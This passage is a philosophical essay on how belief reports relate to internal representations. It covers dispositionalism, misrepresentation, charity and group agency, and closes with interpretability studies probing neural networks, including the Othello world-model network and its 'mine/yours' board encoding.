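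In another experiment, a person ranks 12 items, such as record albums, and then chooses between two that she ranked close together. When she ranks the items again, the album she chose tends to move up and the other to move down. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens only in people who don't remember their first ranking, and that Lieberman and colleagues (2001) found a larger effect in people with amnesia who can't form new conscious memories. They conclude that the process is unconscious. But in 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the rankings could move apart even if nobody changed their mind. A first ranking is only a rough guide to what someone prefers, and her choice gives more information. If she chose the album ranked seventh over the one ranked sixth, she probably liked it better all along, and her second ranking is likely to reflect that. This explanation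 would also apply to people with amnesia.

The clearest evidence for structured representations comes from two simpler effects. In *semantic priming*, people decide faster that "nurse" is a word after reading "doctor" than after reading an unrelated word. This suggests that thinking of one thing makes related concepts easier to activate. Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then flashed up a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. This made them quicker to respond to an 8, but flashing up an 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3. If the sentence had simply linked the two numbers, we would expect the effect in both directions. Because it occurred only in the direction of the valid inference, the result suggests that people made the inference unconsciously, using the structure of the sentence.

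Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that a disposition to act produces no action until some mental event occurs, just as a fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. If that event is the activation of a representation, they think the representation has the best claim to be the belief. They also argue that representations can be true or false, while it is unclear what it would mean for a disposition to be true.

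Schwitzgebel can allow that representations help to explain behaviour, since he denies only that believing consists in having them. If aliens arrived who learned our languages, told stories, made discoveries, and felt surprise and doubt, he thinks we would know that they had beliefs without first examining their brains. If a representationalist agrees, the right dispositions seem to be enough for belief, whatever produces them. A representationalist who disagrees has to say that the aliens might believe nothing at all. She could answer that we would be making a very good guess about what was inside them, and that further evidence could prove us wrong. This answer is consistent, but it makes our confidence in ordinary belief reports depend on discoveries about the brain that nobody has yet made.

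The experiments support the claim that people sometimes think with structured representations. None of them shows that every true report of the form "S believes that p" corresponds to a stored representation with the content p, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum don't claim that every such report does.

### Content as a gloss

Even if we found the representation that sent Cynthia to the fridge, we would have to decide what it represents. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014), argues that scientists' own statements about content are partly a matter of convenience. One of her examples is a mechanism in the brain that keeps the eyes in place. It receives signals about how fast an eye is moving and produces a signal for where the eye is. Mathematically, it computes an integral:

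position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt.

If the eye turns at 100 degrees a second for a twentieth of a second, the mechanism integrates that velocity and changes its signal for the eye's position by five degrees. In another system, the same mechanism would still compute an integral, but its states would have nothing to do with eyes. Egan concludes that the scientific theory of the mechanism specifies only the mathematical function and how the brain computes it. "This signal represents the position of the eye" is a *gloss*, which we add to explain how the computation helps the animal to see.

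On this view, different purposes can justify different glosses. We might describe the dog's state as representing a cat when explaining why it is barking at this oak, and as representing a moving shape when explaining how its visual system works. If so, examining the dog's brain wouldn't reveal a single content to compare with the passer-by's sentence. Shea would object that contents can't just be our way of talking, because they explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. Egan can reply that a gloss has to fit what the mechanism responds to in its normal surroundings, so we can get it wrong even if more than one gloss is right.

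### Beliefs that we ascribe to ourselves

Angela Mendelovici thinks content requires more than dispositions or useful internal states. Her paper *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions* defines a belief as a cognitive state that represents a proposition and involves taking it to be true. She argues that there are only two ways to represent anything. Conscious experience can present a content, or someone can ascribe a content to something, as when we let a salt shaker stand for a getaway car.

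When you aren't thinking about the Eiffel Tower, your belief that it is in Paris involves no experience. In Mendelovici's view, you have this belief because you are disposed to accept its content as your own when it comes to mind. Even a conscious thought often contains less than we suppose. Someone may think that the mental *supervenes* on the physical (that there can be no mental difference without a physical one) with little in mind apart from the word and a vague image of one thing on top of another. Her thought has its full content because she is disposed to give that definition if she asks herself what she means.

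Having an internal state with the right causal role is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for belief. Cynthia may store nothing about three cheap beers and still believe that there are at least three, because she would accept that she believes it. Conversely, a state that guides her behaviour would not be a belief if she neither experienced it nor ascribed it to herself, because it would have no content.

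An interpreter can't supply the missing content either. If Mendelovici decides that her pen stands for the person with the longest hair on earth, it does so for her and anyone who accepts her decision, but not for a passing cat. Likewise, a passer-by's ascription can't make a dog's state represent anything *for the dog*. Mendelovici allows that there may be other useful notions of belief. We could use the word for a pattern of dispositions, an internal state with a certain role, or whatever an interpretation assigns to a system, and even an insect or a machine without consciousness could have beliefs in these senses. But she doesn't count such beliefs as representing anything.

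Like dispositionalism, her view makes belief depend on dispositions, but only on dispositions to accept a content as one's own. On her account, someone who behaves as if one race were inferior but sincerely denies that it is doesn't believe that it is, while Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case. Her account also makes it hard to attribute beliefs to the dog when it isn't thinking about them, because it is unclear whether a dog can accept a content as its own.

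All of this depends on her claim that only experience and ascription can produce content. Teleosemantics, which explains content by biological function, implies that a state can represent danger without anyone experiencing or ascribing that content. People who accept teleosemantics have no reason to deny that Cynthia's internal states represent things, whatever she would say about herself.

### Coherence

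An interpretation has to make sense of a system's behaviour as a whole. Theories that identify beliefs and desires with real internal representations don't require this, because each representation can get its content separately. Shea (2026), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that this difference matters for deciding what counts as an agent. The paper is about AI systems, but one of its examples is a person at a buffet who wants to eat and also wants his friends to think well of him. To make progress on either goal, the person has to weigh the two against each other in a fairly stable way.

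Suppose we could measure both goals in units, and the man starts with 12 snacks on his plate. At noon he gives up three snacks to gain one unit of his friends' respect. Five minutes later he gives up that unit of respect to get two snacks. Each exchange may seem worthwhile to him at the time, but he ends up with 11 snacks and the same amount of respect he started with. If he does this ten times, he will have lost ten snacks without gaining any respect.

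If we ascribe goals to the man only from his behaviour, it is hard to say how much he wants either thing, because no stable pattern in it supports an answer. So on Shea's account, theories based on behaviour already require some coherence. But the man could have a real internal representation of each goal and calculate correctly from whichever is active. A theory based on internal representations would therefore have to add a requirement that something in him keeps his goals and actions reasonably consistent. Shea thinks agents characteristically have mechanisms for this, and need them more as their ways of choosing actions become more complex, because one action can then undo another in more ways.

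Shea doesn't require perfect coherence, and he notes that people are often quite incoherent. The man at the buffet may have an internal state that represents his friends' respect as a goal, so a report that he wants their respect could match that state exactly and still be a poor guide to what he will do in five minutes. The remark about the chess program's queen was a good guide to its play, even though it matched nothing inside the program.

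## How misrepresentation bears on the truth of attributed beliefs

A belief report can be true even when the belief it reports is false. "Ptolemy believed that the sun goes round the earth" is true, although the sun does not go round the earth. If the believer has an internal state whose content differs from that of the that-clause, then either the state or the attributed proposition could be false without the other being false.

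Suppose Ben thinks Bronwyn is in her office, when in fact she has gone next door to the meeting room. The fire alarm sounds, and Ann tells the warden, "Ben believes Bronwyn is in the building." We can ask three questions:

- Is Ann's report true? That depends on whether Ben believes that Bronwyn is in the building.
- Is Ben's internal state accurate? No, because it puts Bronwyn in the wrong room.
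- Is the attributed proposition true? Yes, because Bronwyn is in the building.

Ben's mistake makes no difference if the warden only needs a list of who is inside, but he will go to the wrong room if she sends him to fetch Bronwyn.

### What each rule for reports allows

Let S be the set of possible worlds in which Ben's state is accurate, and let P be the set in which the attributed proposition is true. The rules for belief reports differ in how S and P must be related for the report to be true.

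Under the identity rule, the state's content S and the attributed proposition P are the same set, so the state is accurate exactly when the proposition is true. If S only has to entail P, so that S ⊆ P, an accurate state still guarantees a true proposition, and a false proposition guarantees an inaccurate state. But the proposition can be true while the state is inaccurate, because the actual world can be in P without being in S, as it is when Bronwyn is next door.

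If the content of a state only has to be similar to the proposition we attribute, the accuracy of the state doesn't guarantee the truth of the proposition, or vice versa. Suppose a girl glances at a page of dots, and her approximate state is accurate for any number from 35 to 45. Her teacher says, "She believes there are forty dots." If there are 43, her state is accurate but the attributed proposition is false. The reverse can't happen with this report, because forty is within her range. But it can happen if the teacher says "forty-odd", meaning 40 to 49. If there are 48 dots, that proposition is true but her state is inaccurate.

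| The state | The attributed proposition | Identical contents | State's content entails the proposition | Similar contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | True | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Inaccurate | False | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Inaccurate | True | Impossible | Possible (Bronwyn is next door) | Possible (48 dots, "forty-odd") |
| Accurate | False | Impossible | Impossible | Possible (43 dots, "forty") |

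Some theories require more than identical contents, or something different, but still imply that the attributed proposition is true exactly when the belief is accurate. Chalmers requires the believer's proposition and the attributed one to ascribe the same properties to the same things, so both are true or both are false. Crimmins and Perry keep the attributed proposition as the content of one of the believer's beliefs. Pierre then has one true belief and one false belief about whether London is pretty, whether or not it is. Bach leaves the relation between that-clause and belief open, so his view allows all four rows unless he restricts it.

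A supporter of the identity rule can also say that Ben has two beliefs, a false one that Bronwyn is in her office and a true one that she is in the building, each with its own state. But this requires a separate state for everything Ben believes about where she is, which is the difficulty Schwitzgebel raised about Cynthia and the beer. A dispositionalist doesn't need such states, so on that view there may be nothing inside Ben whose accuracy we could compare with the truth of the proposition.

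Whether *the belief* is false seems to depend on how we pick it out. If we use a that-clause, as in "Ben's belief that Bronwyn is in the building", the belief seems to be true if and only if she is in the building. If we pick it out as whatever made Ben go to the office, its own content determines whether it is true. Ben's case is not a problem because we can describe him in both ways and explain the difference.

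The case of the child looking at the donkey is harder. Her internal state covers both horses and donkeys, so it is accurate. Her father says, "She believes there's a horse in the field, but she's wrong." Under the identity rule, his report is false, so she doesn't have the mistaken belief he ascribes to her. Under the similarity rule, his report can be true, and then she is wrong even though nothing in her head misrepresents the animal. That sounds odd, but the accuracy of her internal state and the falsity of the ascribed belief can both help explain what happens to her. If she runs to the fence with a carrot and the donkey eats it, her accurate state explains her success. If her teacher asks her to draw a horse and she draws what she saw, the false belief explains why the teacher corrects her.

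### The frog and the pellet

Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small lead pellets flicked past them. Whether a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, as most people would say it does, depends on which belief we attribute to it.

| What we say the frog believes is in front of it | A fly goes past | An edible beetle goes past | A lead pellet goes past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | True | False | False |
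| A small dark moving thing | True | True | True |
| Food | True | True | False |

The frog does the same thing each time. According to the top row, it is wrong about the beetle and the pellet; according to the middle row, it is never wrong; and according to the bottom row, it is wrong only about the pellet. Three observers, each using a different row, could therefore agree about everything they saw the frog do and still disagree about how often it was mistaken.

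A theory of content might tell us what the frog's state represents, but the theories disagree. Neander's favours a small dark moving thing, because that is what the frog's visual system responds to. Papineau's favours food, because snapping feeds the frog only if food is there. Even if we knew which was right, we could still describe the state with a sentence that has a different content. Suppose the state represents a small dark moving thing and we report that the frog believes there is food. When the pellet goes past, the state is accurate but the proposition we attributed is false. If the state represented flies and we said "food", the beetle would make the state inaccurate and the proposition true, as in Ben's case. So when we say the frog is mistaken, we could be reporting a discovery about the frog or a consequence of our choice of words.

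Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, quote a remark of Fodor's that suggests a way to choose. Macbeth sometimes starts at the mere appearance of a dagger, but he can find out that there was no dagger, whereas the frog cannot tell flies from pellets. Fodor took this to distinguish our case from the frog's. Bielecka and Miłkowski treat the ability to detect an error as evidence about what a state represents.

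We could apply this to the frog by giving it plenty of pellets and beetles. If it learned to ignore the pellets but kept eating the beetles, it would be treating snapping at pellets, but not at beetles, as a mistake. That fits "food" better than "fly" or "small dark moving thing". But the learning might have given the frog a new state, in which case the change in behavior wouldn't show what the old state represented. And if the frog never stopped snapping at pellets, "food" could still be right, since the frog might just be bad at learning.

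### Misrepresentation and failed actions

Bielecka and Miłkowski also argue that fallible rational agents must have internal representations, because otherwise we couldn't explain why some sensible actions fail. Alice, a student, is waiting for a bus to the university at a stop that is only a pole, with no timetable. She remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05. The company cancelled the service yesterday, and she hasn't heard. Sitting there won't get her to the university, but she isn't being irrational. The argument goes as follows:

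1. Alice is instrumentally rational, meaning that she chooses suitable means to her ends.
2. If she is instrumentally rational and represents her situation adequately, she chooses means that are likely to succeed.
3. The means she has chosen are not likely to succeed.
4. So either she is not instrumentally rational or she does not represent her situation adequately.
5. So she does not represent her situation adequately.

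The argument doesn't depend on language. Bielecka and Miłkowski make the same point about a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already dug up.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that Alice fails to represent her situation adequately, which is also true of something that represents nothing at all. To conclude that she *mis*represents the bus service, we must already accept that she represents it. An opponent could say that Alice has a habit of sitting by the pole at nine and that the habit no longer suits her circumstances. Bielecka and Miłkowski can't dismiss this by saying that habits aren't rational, because they allow habitual and even instinctive actions to be instrumentally rational. They reply that their opponents must explain how agents can be rational without representations.

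Their second argument concerns learning. In some experiments, people learn to hold back a movement in response to a signal that the experimenters have masked so that nobody notices it. Suppose Bob takes part, does badly at first and then improves. He can't say what went wrong, because he never knew about the signal, so we can't explain his early failures by a mistaken belief he was aware of. Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that some mechanism inside him misrepresented the situation and then corrected itself. On their view, Bob improves because that mechanism's representations become more accurate.

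Bielecka and Miłkowski think a mechanism misrepresents only if something that uses its states is sensitive to whether they are accurate. On their view, not every self-correcting device has representations. A Watt governor slows a steam engine that is running too fast, but it can't detect that its own measurement of the speed is wrong. A more advanced controller could be sensitive to accuracy by comparing two independent speed gauges. If one reads 90 turns a minute and the other 110, at least one must be inaccurate, and the controller can respond to that.

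This raises the standard of evidence for Bob. His improvement shows that something in him adjusts to signals he doesn't notice, but that mechanism could be more like the governor than the controller with two gauges. Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that the evidence makes their hypothesis credible but doesn't settle the details. They also acknowledge that they won't persuade someone who regards rationality as only a useful way of describing behaviour.

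Even if both arguments succeed, they don't determine which sentence we should use to ascribe the belief. If Alice's state is inaccurate, "a bus will come at about 9:05", "there is still a direct bus from here" and "the service is the same as last week" are all false, and believing any of them would explain why she is sitting there. Her failure is a reason to think that something in her is wrong about the bus, but not that any of these sentences has exactly the same content as that state.

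### Charity

If we could explain any odd behaviour by ascribing a false belief, ascriptions would be too easy to make. Davidson's *principle of charity* limits how much error an interpreter may ascribe. Suppose an interpreter knows neither a man's language nor his beliefs, and he says the same sentence whenever it rains. It could mean "it's raining", in which case he is right each time, or "it's snowing", if he constantly mistakes rain for snow. Unless she assumes that he is right about most things, nothing he says can help her choose. Davidson concluded that we can interpret people only by taking most of their beliefs to be true.

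Charity can also lead us to reinterpret a familiar word. In Davidson's example, you and a friend are watching a ketch sail by, and he says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. Your friend may have misjudged the position of the mast. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more plausibly uses "yawl" a little differently from you and is right about the boat. The same reasoning suggests that the child has a true belief, that there is one of *those* animals in the field, and that her mistake concerns the word "horse". Burge's argument about Alf is a reason to doubt this, since we normally take people to mean what their words mean.

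For an interpretationist, the best interpretation of a person determines whether a belief report is true, and the principle of charity makes an interpretation worse the more falsehoods it ascribes. Charity therefore connects the truth of a report with the truth of the attributed proposition. A representationalist does not include charity in her definition of belief. On her view, if most of someone's internal states are inaccurate, most of that person's beliefs are false, unless the theory of content rules this out.

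Bielecka and Miłkowski think that the principle of charity makes Alice's case hard to explain. They cite Victoria McGeer's worry that it is unclear how an interpreter can maximise the rationality and coherence of someone's beliefs while ascribing a false one. They also cite Dennett's admission that mistakes leave a gap in explanations from the intentional stance. They answer that in a case like Alice's, charity supports ascribing a false belief, because doing so preserves her rationality.

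Alice's behaviour makes much more sense if we attribute to her one false belief, that a bus is coming, alongside true ones about where the university is and what buses do. Suppose instead that she knows there is no bus and simply wants to sit beside a pole. A principle that counted only true beliefs would favour this interpretation, because it contains no error. But it doesn't explain why she keeps looking down the road, or why she gets up and leaves when a neighbour tells her about the cancellation.

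A follower of Davidson can agree. Charity limits total error and calls for coherent beliefs and intelligible actions as well as true beliefs, so Alice's mistake is not a counterexample to it. The more serious complaint is that nobody has said how to weigh these demands, or how many false beliefs we may ascribe to avoid treating one action as irrational. Bielecka and Miłkowski regard the indeterminacy that Dennett accepts as a defect in a theory of representation.

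### Getting things wrong in the same way every time

A cockroach has short appendages at its rear that are sensitive to moving air. When the air moves fast enough, certain neurons fire and the insect runs. Artiga, in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Teleosemantics*, says that this firing means something like "there is a predator around", because natural selection preserved the mechanism for the times when a predator was there. Most gusts probably have other causes, so the state is probably false most of the time. It can still be useful, just as a vervet monkey's alarm call can be useful even if it is usually false.

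An interpreter who wanted to ascribe mostly true beliefs would choose a different content. "The air is moving fast" is true whenever the cockroach runs, but it doesn't explain why running is sensible. "There may be a predator" explains the running and is much less often wrong, but ascribing it implies that an insect has the idea of a possibility. Teleosemantics can therefore imply that an animal is nearly always mistaken when charity implies that it is nearly always right.

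The cockroach is at least right occasionally. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, is interested in states that are never right. On her definition, a representation R of a property P *reliably misrepresents* for an organism if

- R represents P,
- whenever the organism uses R to ascribe P to something, it is wrong, and
- it does so reliably in the presence of some particular type of condition.

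Her main example is colour. Some philosophers think that nothing is really coloured. If they are right, everyone who sees a ripe tomato as red is mistaken in the same way every time. These experiences would still be useful for telling ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Some thoughts about colour could also be true, such as the thought that red is more like orange than like blue, since this isn't a claim that anything *is* red.

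Similarly, someone whose clock is always ten minutes fast can catch the 8:55 bus every day by learning to leave the house when the clock shows 9:05. Success therefore doesn't guarantee that the representation behind it was accurate. This complicates the claim that accuracy explains success, although Bielecka and Miłkowski never said that accuracy was the only possible explanation.

Mendelovici uses such cases against *tracking theories*, which explain content by causal or similar relations between a state and the world. She argues that these theories, which include teleosemantics, can't allow for *clean* cases of reliable misrepresentation, in which the error is useful, has a robust cause and lasts over many generations. Suppose a state in some species once represented P, but P has disappeared and the state now occurs in the presence of another property, Q. If responding to Q helps the animals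 survive, natural selection will eventually favour the state for that reason. According to teleosemantics, the state will then represent Q and will no longer misrepresent.

Artiga replies that teleosemantics can allow for a lot of reliable error. He says a toad that grows up in a laboratory and sees only nutritious pellets will misrepresent them as flies all its life. If flies died out, every toad could do the same until selection changed what the state represents, which might take centuries. But this example, too, depends on which sentence we use to ascribe the toad's belief. If the toad's state represents food rather than flies, it represents the nutritious pellets correctly.

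His other example, the Ebbinghaus illusion, doesn't have this problem. Two circles of the same size look different because one is surrounded by larger circles and the other by smaller ones. People misjudge the sizes every time, as a by-product of a visual system that usually represents size correctly. Mendelovici can reply that the state representing a given size is accurate on other occasions, so not every use of that representation is false.

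Artiga concedes that, under teleosemantics, if property Q explains why selection preserved a state, the state can't represent some other property P. He considers this harmless because it only restates the theory. Any account of what is sufficient for representing Q will exclude cases that meet its conditions without representing Q. This is true, but the objection remains, because if a state really could meet the conditions and represent P instead, the account is wrong about what is sufficient. Mendelovici maintains that colour might be such a case.

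She adds that teleosemantics makes it too easy to prove that colours are real. We have experiences of red, and these presumably helped our ancestors, so according to the theory some things must have been red. Artiga accepts the inference and says that scientists reason in the same way. For example, some researchers think that evolution gave mammals a fear of spiders. Critics object that only about 35 of the 35,000 kinds of spider are poisonous, which seems too few to have made the fear worthwhile. Both sides assume that if mammals evolved to represent this danger, the danger must have existed.

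The comparison supports Artiga up to a point, but we can count poisonous spiders without a theory of content, whereas the dispute about colour is partly about which property to look for. A teleosemanticist can say that an experience of red represents a way of reflecting light, which tomatoes certainly have. If that is right, but the word "red" stands for a simple quality that nothing has, then the experience of the tomato is accurate, while the proposition we attribute when we say "she believes the tomato is red" is false. Mendelovici would reject this account, because she thinks the experience itself has the content that the tomato is red. Without a shared account of what the experience represents, the two sides can't agree on whether it has ever been inaccurate.

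### Groups whose members vote tactically

People also ascribe beliefs to companies, courts and political parties. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups really are agents, with beliefs that we can't simply infer from their members' beliefs. Their argument relies on what can happen when a group votes on several connected questions.

Suppose a party of three members, A, B and C, is deciding whether to support cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. They agree that the party should support cuts if and only if three premises are true: emissions cause global warming, cuts won't harm the economy, and cuts won't restrict liberty too much. The party votes on each premise and derives its conclusion from the results. List and Pettit call this a *premise-based procedure*.

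| | Emissions cause warming | Cuts won't harm the economy | Cuts won't restrict liberty too much | The party should support cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B believes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C believes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The party's view if all vote honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The party's view if B and C vote "no" on every premise | No | No | No | No |

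If everyone votes honestly, each premise gets at least two votes, so the party supports cuts although two of its three members are against them. List and Pettit take such a result to show that the group can have a mind of its own. But B and C care most about the conclusion, so each votes against every premise to make sure the party doesn't support cuts. The party now officially denies that emissions cause warming, although all three members believe they do.

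Moen uses a similar example against List and Pettit in *Redundant Group Agency*. List and Pettit use Dennett's intentional stance to judge whether a group is an agent, and under that stance we expect an agent to respond to evidence. In the example, the evidence is overwhelming and every member accepts it, yet the party gets the answer wrong. To explain why, we have to look at what B and C want and how they expect the vote to go. Moen concludes that the members are the agents, and that treating the party as another agent adds nothing.

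If "the party believes that emissions don't cause warming" is true, then the party has a false belief, but no member has an inaccurate internal state on the subject. The party's clearest representation of the false content is a recorded vote, which is a conventional representation. Alice's mistake about the bus was different because any inaccurate state she had was in her own head.

A group can reach a conclusion that none of its members accepts, even when all of them are honest. Moen describes a procedure that gives different questions to different experts. Suppose a council's engineers decide whether a bridge is unsafe, and its lawyers decide whether the council must close the bridge if it is unsafe. The engineers think the bridge is unsafe but that the council needn't close it. The lawyers think the council must close an unsafe bridge but that this one is safe. The council accepts each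 group's answer to its own question and concludes that it must close the bridge, which no engineer or lawyer believes. Moen thinks such cases are rare and tactical voting is common, though he infers that tactical voting is common from people's incentives, not from a count of actual votes.

Moen also considers whether individuals have the same problem. Linda ignores the evidence about warming because she wants to keep consuming as much as she does. Like the party, she denies something obvious, but she contains no smaller agents casting dishonest votes. It is unclear why this difference should matter to an interpretationist, who judges a system by its behaviour. If the party regularly denies whatever would commit it to cutting emissions, we can predict its denials about as well as Linda's. Moen needs to show that tactical voting makes groups harder to predict than wishful thinking makes individuals.

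Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, supports a different reply. He holds that a group's authorised voice, which may be a spokesperson or a voting procedure, determines the group's attitudes rather than reporting attitudes it already had. On this view, the party believes that emissions don't cause warming once it has adopted that position through its procedure, whatever its members think in private. It can't later excuse itself by claiming to have been misinformed about its own attitudes. The belief may still be false, because the procedure determines only what the party believes.

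Pettit also says that an agent needs to be reliable only in normal circumstances. A robot that sets fallen bottles upright is still an agent even if strange lighting sometimes misleads it. Perhaps tactical voting affects a party as strange lighting affects the robot. This reply works only if tactical voting is abnormal, but B and C have an ordinary reason to do it.

To prevent inconsistent views, Pettit recommends that members take provisional votes, check whether the results fit together, and reconsider if they don't. This would help with inconsistent majorities, but it wouldn't catch B and C, because their votes give the party a consistent set of views in which it rejects every premise and the conclusion. List and Pettit's remedy for dishonest voting is to give members an incentive to be honest, for instance by creating a culture in which members earn each other's approval by saying what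 they think. Moen points out that List and Pettit admit it is difficult to see how to bring this about.

*Groups as fictional agents* (2025) accepts that treating a group as an agent can be a useful fiction but holds that the real agents are individuals. If so, "the party believes that emissions don't cause warming" isn't literally true. The party has no belief that could be false, only a statement in its records that three people know is false.

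## Comparing ascribed sentences with internal states in AI systems

A party's voting record is public, but we can't look inside Cynthia's head to check whether something there means that there is beer in the fridge. Artificial neural networks are easier to examine. A network turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. Researchers can record these numbers, called *activations*, and run the same input again with some of them changed. They often also know exactly what data the network learned from. So we can compare a sentence about what the network believes with the states that produce its behaviour, although the activations aren't labelled with what they mean.

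### What a probe can show

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read a property off another network's activations. Suppose a network processes descriptions of gardens, and we want to know whether its activations carry information about where the cat is. We record the activations for thousands of descriptions, label each record "tree" or "shed", and train the probe to give the right label. Then we test it on descriptions it hasn't met. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation x by a weight w, adds up the results and answers "tree" if

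w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + k > 0,

where k is a constant. A *nonlinear* probe can combine the activations in more complicated ways.

If the probe does well, the activations carry information about where the cat is, but the network may never use that information. A powerful probe may also have computed the answer from simpler information in the activations. Or the task may be too easy. If the descriptions contain the word "tree" whenever the cat is in one, a probe could succeed even if the network does nothing more than encode that word.

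Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, suggests comparing a probe's score with a *floor*, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a *ceiling*, which is the best that anyone could do with the whole input. The useful figure is then

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One of Garg's tests concerns probes that read from a language model's internal states whether a statement is true. A language model is a network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text, and researchers have taken these probes as evidence that such models represent truth. For statements that compare two numbers, a classifier that saw only the letters and words of each statement was right at least 97 per cent of the time, so a probe's success on those statements is weak evidence that the model represents truth. But when Garg trained the classifier on the number statements and tested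 it on statements about Spanish translations, it was right 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. The probes scored 97 per cent on the same test, which closed 94 per cent of the gap between the classifier's score and a perfect one.

Something in the activations therefore distinguishes true statements from false ones across quite different subjects. It might represent either truth or what most people would accept, since the two nearly always coincide in statements like these.

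### The Othello network

The best-known use of probes concerns Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network to predict a legal next move, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of the squares played, such as C5, in order. The training data included neither the board nor the rules.

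After training, the network's first choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. It can't simply have memorised the games, because when Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opened at C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games, the error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20.4 per cent of the squares wrong, only slightly better than with an untrained network. Nonlinear probes got as few as 1.7 per cent wrong, compared with about 25 per cent with an untrained network. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not linearly.

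To find out whether the network used this representation, the researchers changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as a different colour, which changed the set of legal moves. They then took as many of the network's most likely moves as there were legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

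The probes were nonlinear, which still left room for doubt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. The edits make this less likely, since the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, but the researchers had used the probe to choose the edits.

### "Black" and "mine"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler description in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They trained linear probes on the same network, labelling each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

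| What the probe had to read off each square | Kind of probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white or empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours or empty | Linear | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains why the choice of words matters so much. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let b be 1 if black is playing and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and b are equal and white when they differ. If the activations contain only m and b, a linear probe has to work with um + vb + k, for some weights u and v. To get all four cases right, it would need

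u + v + k > 0 and −u − v + k > 0 for the black discs, and
u − v + k < 0 and −u + v + k < 0 for the white ones.

Adding the first two conditions gives k > 0, and adding the last two gives k < 0, so no linear probe can meet all four, although a linear probe can easily decode m alone.

Editing became simpler too. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.723 to 0.10. When they erased a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

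"The network represents E6 as black" correctly described which boards the network distinguished but misdescribed how it encoded them. When black is playing, "E6 is black" and "E6 is mine" are true of the same boards. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can infer one from the other, just as Ben can infer "Ann is hungry" from Ann's "I'm hungry". "Mine" may not be the exact content either. The network predicts moves for both players, so a disc that is "mine" on one turn is "yours" on the next. "The same colour as the current player's discs" fits the evidence equally well and doesn't suggest that the network has an idea of itself.

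### What later work has added

Garg's results support the second description. A classifier that uses which player placed each disc, but ignores all the changes of colour, can correctly label 80 per cent of squares as black, white or empty. In Garg's test, the linear probe for those labels scored 74 per cent, below this baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent, closing 92 per cent of the gap between its own baseline and a perfect score.

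The finding extends beyond one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Mistral, and reported that the models learned similar features of the board. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), other researchers found linear representations of the board even in single-layer networks.

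But the network doesn't always seem to need its representation of the board to predict legal moves. If it computed the position first and then the moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move onwards, the correct moves often appeared before the correct board. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, so perhaps the network uses both methods. A representationalist who explains a prediction by saying "it believes that E6 is black" therefore has to check that the board representation caused that prediction.

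Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gives to illegal moves, not only whether its first choice is legal. This probability rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58. They also cite a study by Vafa and colleagues of a network trained on championship games instead of random ones. That network would predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, even though both led to the same board. If one of its states represented the board and controlled its moves, it should have treated the two openings alike. A good probe score for such a network doesn't establish that it has a belief about the board that it uses consistently.

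### What fixes the content of a network's states

We say that the network represents square C5 because the researchers used "C5" for the square in the third row and fifth column. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) calls this pairing of symbols and squares a convention, and the network had no way of learning it. If we turn the board through 180 degrees, C5 swaps with F4 and every other square swaps with its opposite, but the starting position looks the same and every legal game is still legal. Reflecting the board in either diagonal also preserves the starting position and the legality of every game. So there are at least four ways to pair the symbols with the squares, and random legal games give no reason to prefer one. The dog's chain of states for the four landmarks had the same problem, because it matched the garden in both directions.

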